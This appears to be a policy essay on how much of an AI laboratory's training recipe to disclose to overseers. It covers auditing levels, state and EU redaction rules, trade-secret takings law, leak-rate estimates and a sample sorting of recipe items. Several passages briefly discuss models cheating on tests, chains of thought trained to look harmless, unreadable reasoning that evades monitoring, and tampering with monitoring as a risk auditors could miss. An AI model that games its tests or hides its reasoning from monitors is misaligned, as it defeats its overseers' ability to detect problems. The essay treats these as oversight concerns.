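Theft of weights would become a bigger problem than theft of recipes. Aschenbrenner's worst fear was that a hostile state would steal a model capable of automating AI research and use it to catch up at once. Such a model could presumably rediscover many of the methods used to train it. An overseer can study a recipe without a copy of the weights, so a laboratory can guard its weights as tightly as it likes and still allow this kind of oversight.

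### Whether research is already speeding up

Progress in AI accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI finds that its index began rising 90% faster in April, and that METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete began rising 40% faster in October. At roughly the same time, reasoning models arrived and developers used more reinforcement learning. A new training method could therefore explain the acceleration without automated research.

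The index hasn't risen much faster since then either. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI's score rose from 150.0 to 159.4, or about 13 points a year, close to the trend. If AI systems had already made research several times faster, we would expect a steeper rise, unless further progress was getting harder at the same time or OpenAI was holding back better models.

Laboratories' own figures sound more dramatic, but they tend to measure how much code AI writes. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya reported that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. A few months earlier, Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He added that human programmers would still have to decide what to build, how it fits with other people's code and whether it is secure.

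That caveat matters a lot for the speed of research. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that work, instantly and without mistakes. They still have 55% of their old workload, so they can work at most 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's code lowers that figure, and so does waiting for chips, because writing the code faster doesn't make an experiment run faster.

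Outsiders can't easily do better than these rough calculations. METR studied how fast research is accelerating at Anthropic, but the company's redactions keep most of the best evidence from the public.

### The case that losing a lead is partly a gain

The discussion so far has treated losing a lead as a harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* starts from nearly the opposite view. It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 and to make almost all AI research public. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, objected to AI projects "hoarding their secrets" for competitive reasons.

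The argument is that a better algorithm is valuable to a company mainly because its competitors don't have it, so each company races to find the next one first. If everyone could see every new method immediately, nobody would gain much by being first.

The AI Futures Project gives the chain of thought as one example. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, because this helps them notice when something is wrong. But a model that reasoned in an unreadable internal form might be more capable, and each company has a reason to work on one in case its competitors do. If all research were public, a company that built such a model would make its own system harder to monitor and then have to share the advantage with everyone.

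Kokotajlo and his colleagues also worry that if AI systems come to do most important work, a company or government with much better systems than anyone else could gain enormous influence. Sharing methods helps others keep up, so that no single group gets that far ahead. In the earlier inequality, *L* is the value of the lead that a leak would destroy. On this view, part of that loss is a benefit to the rest of the world.

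A leak through an overseer would provide much less of that benefit than a rule requiring every company to share its methods. The racing argument depends on what companies expect. A company has little reason to hurry if it knows its methods will be public tomorrow, but if it thinks there is a 1% chance of a leak this year, it has almost as much reason as before. A leak to a single rival might even intensify the race, because it puts two laboratories level while both still have secrets to gain. The argument about power applies better to leaks, since a rival that catches up limits the leader's power regardless of how it caught up.

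The AI Futures Project's approach also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. He wants the careful leader to have a long lead so that it has time to slow down, whereas the AI Futures Project wants to make leads less rewarding so that nobody needs one to slow down. Removing the lead could produce the neck-and-neck race he fears unless there is a working agreement on pace, in which case the leader wouldn't need the extra time.

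*AI 2040* concedes that published methods would also reach people who haven't agreed to anything. In the scenario, researchers come close to a model that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data, and everyone can see it. The breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The AI Futures Project answers that covert projects would be short of chips. It assumes one might have the equivalent of 500,000 advanced chips when the world had about 200 million, or 0.25% of the total. This shortage is reassuring if progress depends mostly on computing power, but much less so if somebody finds a method that needs very little of it.

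A critic in the online discussion of the scenario thinks such a discovery is likely. He argues that AI advanced so quickly because laboratories gave their insights away, as Google did with the transformer, and he would like to slow the whole field by stopping anything found inside OpenAI from spreading. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits, but that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The critic still wants overseers to see the methods he would keep from the public and other laboratories. He would have Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones.

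Sharing methods may also weaken the incentive to invest in finding them. For the AI Futures Project, that is largely the purpose of sharing, since it wants algorithms to improve more slowly. But companies also pay for safety research with the money they earn from being ahead. Anthropic spent about four years studying the inner workings of its models with no commercial return, according to Amodei, and published all of the work. So that kind of research doesn't require secrecy, but a company with no advantage over its competitors might find it harder to afford.

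## What follows for the design of disclosure

A disclosure rule can treat the parts of a training recipe differently. Most of the competitive risk in showing a recipe to overseers comes from a few insights that are easy to remember and that rivals wouldn't soon find on their own. If overseers can do without those insights, a laboratory can show them nearly everything else with little risk. Otherwise, the risk depends heavily on who reads the insights, where and when.

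### Which parts overseers need

Buck and Anders rank inside information about safety training above algorithms and architecture, because most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on those details. A model could learn to cheat on its tests whether its developer used GRPO or PPO. This holds only for models built roughly like today's transformers, so an overseer would still want to know about a radically new design.

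Buck also wants to know how much pressure training puts on the chain of thought. A laboratory can create such pressure without meaning to, and a METR staff member writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that several companies have reported training on the chain of thought by accident. Even if a laboratory scores only the final answer, training that makes answers sound harmless may make the reasoning sound harmless too, because the same weights produce both. An overseer who treats the reasoning as evidence therefore has to know what the laboratory rewarded in the answers as well as in the reasoning.

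Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more than this. They define four levels of assurance, and auditors at each level rely less on the company's word:

| Level | What auditors see of the training | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written statements about the process | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Samples of the logs, part of the data, records of computing power used | Problems in anything they didn't sample; secret training runs |
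| 3 | All the data, detailed logs, full access to every model | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | The same, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They think companies could manage the first level now, for roughly $300,000 to $600,000 an audit. They recommend the second, at $1 million or more, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

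Buck and Anders disagree with Brundage and colleagues less than it seems. Buck considers what he would learn if a laboratory told him the truth, while Brundage and colleagues consider how an auditor could find out whether it had. If a laboratory states that it applied no reward to the chain of thought, Buck has much of what he wants. An auditor who doubts the statement has to read the reward code and some training logs, but doesn't need to know the proportions of the training data. So checking a simple claim can take deep access, but only to the part of the training recipe that the claim is about.

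Asking questions is the easiest form of access, and METR has tried it on a large scale. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems, it sent a questionnaire to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It asked, among other things, whether their models had architectures that let them think in a form other than readable text, and all four said no. This is close to ideal, because METR learned the fact about architecture that matters most for oversight without learning anything a rival could use.

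The METR staff member was much less happy with the rest of the process. Every question needed an obvious link to misalignment, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they wanted. For months only a handful of people at METR could discuss the material. When a wider group saw it, they raised many points the first group had missed.

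Overseers can use questions to investigate risks they already suspect, but questions are a poor way to find risks that nobody has thought of. Overseers therefore also need some freedom to browse the training recipe, at least the parts where surprises are likely to matter, such as safety training and the rewards.

### What the law lets laboratories hide

Three American states have passed laws on the risks of frontier AI, and none requires developers to publish their training recipes. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers need to describe their training methods only if they can't explain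 a safeguard without them.

When a developer publishes these documents, it may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The clause doesn't give anyone a right to read that text.

New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has an almost identical redaction clause. But it requires more from the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each kind of risk. The governor signed the rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

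Illinois copied the redaction clause too, but unlike the other two states, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that they are complying with the rules on their frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and may forbid copying or taking notes. The developer then sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

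A private auditor whom the laboratory has chosen and paid can therefore read passages that the state's attorney general can't. This makes sense as a way to prevent thefts like the one from the European Medicines Agency, but it is weaker as oversight. An auditor who depends on the laboratory for next year's contract may not press hard for a document whose relevance is debatable, and the relevance of a training recipe often will be.

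The penalties don't do much to discourage excessive redaction either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If Amodei is even roughly right that some secrets are worth $100 million, a laboratory unsure whether to redact something would rather redact it and risk the fine.

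European law comes much closer to the recipe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must cover:

- the model's architecture and number of weights
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
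- what the model is designed to optimise
- where the data came from and how the developer selected it
- how much computing power the training used

That outlines the training recipe fairly well, but not in enough detail to reproduce it. The officials who receive this information must protect trade secrets, request only what they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. The public gets a summary of the training content and nothing about the methods.

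The AI Office can ask for a description of the architecture, which METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic reportedly don't see, but the evaluators can watch day-to-day events that no document records. A developer could probably satisfy Annex XI with accurate but bland paragraphs that would never lead an official to a problem an evaluator might find quickly.

### Challenging a redaction

Julius Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised earlier drafts of state AI laws for letting developers decide what to redact. This is a real problem because the legal definition of a trade secret covers almost anything that a company keeps secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. That can include a record of what failed or the fact that the company is working on a particular ability.

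He describes two ways this could go wrong. A company might redact something that isn't a trade secret, because nobody is likely to check. Or it might redact a genuine secret that the public needs to judge the risk. For example, a laboratory might invent an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. It could then lawfully redact the whole test, and readers couldn't tell whether the test was any good.

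He proposes a remedy for each. The first is a public-interest exception, under which a company couldn't redact a trade secret if people needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or about how the company manages them. The second is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
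3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend itself or suggest another way to disclose the information.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

American rules on hazardous chemicals let the government challenge trade secret claims, and members of the public can petition it to do so. The redaction clauses that California, New York and Illinois enacted provide for neither challenges nor petitions.

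The procedure seems the better of the two for training recipes, because it counters exaggerated claims without exposing real secrets. But it would need people who can tell whether a method is still secret. Embedded evaluators who have worked at two laboratories might know that both use the same supposedly secret method, but they have promised both not to say so. The attorney general would have to rely on published research or on experts who have made no such promises.

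The public-interest exception would make a laboratory publish a safety-critical secret to everyone, including rivals, when showing it to a few overseers might achieve most of the benefit. Hattingh's third step leaves room for a compromise in which a developer offers to let independent experts read the passage and publish their verdict. He would probably reply that people shouldn't have to trust experts about a risk to their lives. That objection is fair when the secret is the result of a safety test, but much weaker when it is a learning rate.

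### When disclosure counts as taking property

The US Constitution limits forced publication. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and American courts treat trade secrets as property.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under a legal promise of confidentiality. Congress then changed the law to let the agency disclose such data. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data submitted under the promise could be a taking, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the change, because it knew the new terms.

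The Court left the law in place and held that Monsanto could seek compensation, so Hattingh is imprecise in writing that it struck down part of the law. The government can therefore still force companies to disclose secrets, but it may have to pay for them, and a single secret recipe could be very expensive.

A company may not need an explicit promise of secrecy to block disclosure. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products, since tobacco companies had traditionally been able to keep them secret. Hattingh therefore worries that AI laws with unlimited protection for trade secrets will create expectations that later legislators can't easily undo. If he is right, a state that might later want more disclosure should say so now, even if it asks for little at first.

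The takings argument should be much weaker when only an overseer sees the secret. If an auditor reads a recipe on site and is bound to keep it confidential, competitors still don't have it, so it remains valuable to the laboratory. This is another reason to show the expensive parts of a recipe to overseers rather than publish them.

xAI has brought a case that could clarify where the limit lies for training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, its scale, the dates of use and whether it contains personal information. It applies to models released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. xAI argues that the law takes its property, violates its right to free speech and is too vague.

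In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) thinks that xAI will struggle with its property claims, on which the court had not yet ruled in January 2026. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries, which suggests that summaries don't give away anything valuable. xAI's most radical claim is that the law seizes its secrets outright, and Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret. Its more conventional claim is that the law reduces the secrets' value too much. To decide that claim, a court would weigh the economic harm, the public purpose and what xAI could reasonably have expected.

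xAI does have two better arguments. It can't avoid the law's effect on past models by leaving the market now, and the state might meet part of the public interest by showing the information only to regulators. So a court could accept the second argument and still leave overseers with full access.

### How much would leak under stronger rules

Besides the near-total openness of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project considered more guarded versions of its deal between the United States and China. It guessed what share of progress in algorithms would leak under each:

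| Regime | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside secure sites; others get redacted reports | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send anything out | about 14% |

Under total research transparency, each research datacentre would keep the weights, some datasets and settings in an "opaque" database that no human could read directly. Everything else, including code and chains of thought, would go into a second database that the public could query. To protect the weights, only about one megabyte a second could leave the site, and everyone could see what left.

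That limit shows why weights and methods need different protection. Even using the entire connection, a thief would need about 12 days to steal a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and people could notice the theft during that time. The thief would need only 3 milliseconds to send out a 3-kilobyte description of a new training method.

The AI Futures Project calls its percentages very rough and says its members aren't security experts and would welcome better forecasts. The figures are hard to use because the project doesn't say over what period the leaks would happen. Secrecy would be nearly worthless if 47% of new methods leaked within a month, but very valuable if the same share took ten years to leak.

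By these guesses, publishing everything would leak only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, because so much gets out either way. The AI Futures Project expects most leaks under filtered transparency to come from people who work inside the secure site and then go home. These would include auditors, but researchers would presumably outnumber them. Reducing the figure to 14% would require keeping everyone inside, and outsiders would then have to trust whatever the auditors inside decided.

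The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than it fears secret projects. If only officials and company employees could see the evidence, the officials would have to take technical advice from the companies they were regulating. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes. A public record of training would also make it harder for a company or government to give a model hidden loyalties. The AI Futures Project accepts the risk that companies might avoid studying their models' bad behaviour if they couldn't keep the results private.

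A critic of the plan, in an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, raised three other objections:

- *No way to settle disputes*: The plan lets each country see a dangerous method, but not decide what to do about it. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree.
- *China may not want the deal*: The critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may see no need for such an invasive agreement.
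- *Surveillance*: Governments could read almost everything that people do with AI.

The AI Futures Project replied that muddling through with good information would still be better than the present situation, that whichever side was falling behind would want a deal, and that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives. The third objection, about surveillance, mostly concerns how people use AI, and a country could publish training methods without reading anyone's conversations. The first objection applies to every regime, including today's embedded evaluations, because an evaluator who finds something alarming in a training recipe achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on it.

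Companies would also oppose the plan. The METR staff member likes total transparency but calls it "a very tall order", because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead. The staff member expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

### Waiting before telling

A laboratory could also disclose its methods late. In the simple leak-rate model from earlier, a secret with a natural life of *T* months is still secret after *d* months with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where e is about 2.718. If it has already escaped, disclosure costs nothing. If it hasn't, disclosure costs as much as it would have on the first day, because the model assumes that secrets don't age. So waiting *d* months multiplies the expected cost by e^(−*d*/*T*):

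| Natural life of the secret | Cost left after a 6-month delay | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 12 months | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 24 months | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 60 months | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Waiting six months to disclose a secret to an overseer removes most of the risk if the secret is short-lived and hardly any if it is long-lived. If secrets had fixed lives instead, the delay would remove even more of the risk for short-lived ones. After the delay, disclosing a secret that was certain to come out at 6 months would carry no risk, while disclosing one with a fixed life of 60 months would still carry about 81% of the original risk.

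Even the large percentage saving does not justify delaying disclosure to overseers. At a 1% yearly risk of a leak, a laboratory that shows an overseer a 6-month secret loses about a day of lead on average, and waiting saves about half a day. But the overseer then hears about the method half a year late, when three or four newer models might already have topped Epoch AI's index.

Publication, unlike disclosure to an overseer, ends the secret for certain. A laboratory that publishes a 6-month secret at once loses six months of expected lead. If it waits six months, it loses about 2.2 months, and if it waits a year, less than one. Outside researchers can still learn a lot from a year-old method. It therefore makes much more sense to delay the public version of a document than the overseer's version.

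A fixed delay is too long for some methods and too short for others, so a rule could instead make a redaction lapse once the method becomes public. This fits the legal definition of a trade secret, which excludes information that everyone has. The rule could, for example, require a developer to review its redactions every six months and restore any passage whose content had appeared elsewhere.

Rivals would learn something from a lab confirming its method, even if everyone already knew that method. If OpenAI had confirmed in February 2025 that o1 used much the same method as DeepSeek's R1, rivals would have learned that OpenAI had nothing radically better. But that is a small loss compared with giving away the method itself, and it shrinks as newer models come out.

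The states' five-year rule on keeping unredacted text is almost backwards, because it lets developers discard the text when publishing it would harm them less than at any earlier time. In the simple model, even a secret with a natural life of 60 months has a 63% chance of having come out by then. Requiring developers to publish the text at that point, except for passages they could show were still secret and valuable, would do them little harm and would give historians and safety researchers a proper record.

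### A rule from 1945

The US government faced a similar problem when it had to decide what to reveal about the atomic bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report. The rules for what could go into it had two parts. The information had to be worth publishing, either because readers needed it to understand the project or because it would help other scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

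- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could work it out from what they knew, plus the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of about 15 people in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The second condition fits reasoning models fairly well. After OpenAI released o1, competitors could combine what they already knew about reinforcement learning with the knowledge that OpenAI had made something like it work. The fourth condition would cover the settings that DeepSeek left out of its first R1 paper, if a university group could have done in a year what ByteDance's richer team did in about two months.

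The college laboratory standard is cautious, which makes sense for publication because published work reaches everyone. It would withhold the scaling laws behind the Chinchilla finding, because few universities could afford to train that many models. A rule based on what a rich competitor could discover in a year would release much more, but it would also help smaller developers and hostile governments that couldn't have made the discovery themselves.

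The Smyth Report also shows how a redaction can backfire. The first printing mentioned that an unforeseen effect of fission by-products had nearly stopped Hanford's plutonium reactors from working. The next edition omitted the sentence. Soviet translators had both versions, and the Russian edition included the sentence. Anyone comparing the two American versions could see that the Americans thought the sentence mattered. A laboratory that must label every redaction takes a similar risk, so it may be safer to decide what to leave out before publishing anything.

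### Sorting one recipe

To see how these ideas fit together, imagine a laboratory that has just released a reasoning model and already uses a stronger, unreleased successor for its own research. Here is one way to sort eight items from its recipe:

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reinforcement learning algorithm for the released model | Public now | Close variants are already in print |
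| Whether any reward judged the chain of thought | Public now | Everyone who relies on the reasoning needs to know, and a rival gains little |
| Learning rate, clipping limits and similar settings | Public later, after six months | A good team would soon find them, and overseers rarely need them sooner |
| Character training, and how it fits with reinforcement learning for ability | Read on site | Overseers need the details and the chance to be surprised |
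| A new training idea in the unreleased successor | Read on site, by one or two people | The risks of internal use exist now, but so does the lead |
| Architecture | Question only | Overseers mainly need to know whether the model reasons in readable text |
| Scaling findings | Question only | The laboratory can share its forecasts without the formula behind them |
| Exact proportions of the training data | Withheld | Valuable to rivals for years, and of little use for judging safety |

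Fast diffusion is a good reason to be open about the algorithm and the settings. Rivals will soon have them or something equivalent, so after a short wait even publishing them does the laboratory little harm. The laboratory should publish the fact about the chain of thought for a different reason, which is that it is useful to others and almost worthless to a competitor, however slowly it might otherwise spread.

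The successor's new idea hasn't begun to spread fast yet, because competitors haven't seen the product. Suppose the idea would otherwise stay secret for another 14 months, and six evaluators together add a 1% yearly risk of a leak. The expected loss is then about five days of secrecy. If only one of six equally risky evaluators reads about the idea, the loss falls to less than a day. Once the laboratory releases the successor, the idea can move to "public later".

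The scaling findings are a harder case, because they would be harmful if leaked but would help an overseer predict how capable the next model will be. The overseer can get most of that benefit by asking the laboratory for its forecasts, recording them, and comparing each one with the finished model. If the forecasts are repeatedly wrong, or the laboratory's answers contradict what evaluators see in their tests, somebody should be able to read the underlying results on site. Without that right, "question only" means taking the laboratory's word for it, as in the lowest level of audit.

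A laboratory can withhold its data proportions and still allow some checks of the data. If an evaluator suspects that a model was trained on a safety test, the laboratory can search its training data for the test questions while the evaluator watches. Laboratories that sell in Europe would also have to give the AI Office a general description of their data and architecture if it asked, regardless of what they told anyone else.

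The laboratory would probably do the first sorting, since nobody else knows what is in the recipe, and it would be tempted to put embarrassing items in the bottom row. An overseer can't challenge a decision about an item they have never heard of. One fix is to let a single overseer read a complete list of headings, including those for withheld items, and contest any placement in private, along the lines of Hattingh's procedure. The list should stay in the building, since even headings can give something away.

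Disclosing too little is easier to correct than disclosing too much. A laboratory can show an overseer next month what it withheld this month, though that delay could be serious if the model is dangerous, but it can't take back what it has published. So when nobody is sure how widely to share an item, it is usually best to start by letting one or two overseers read it on site, because they can then say whether anyone else needs to see it.
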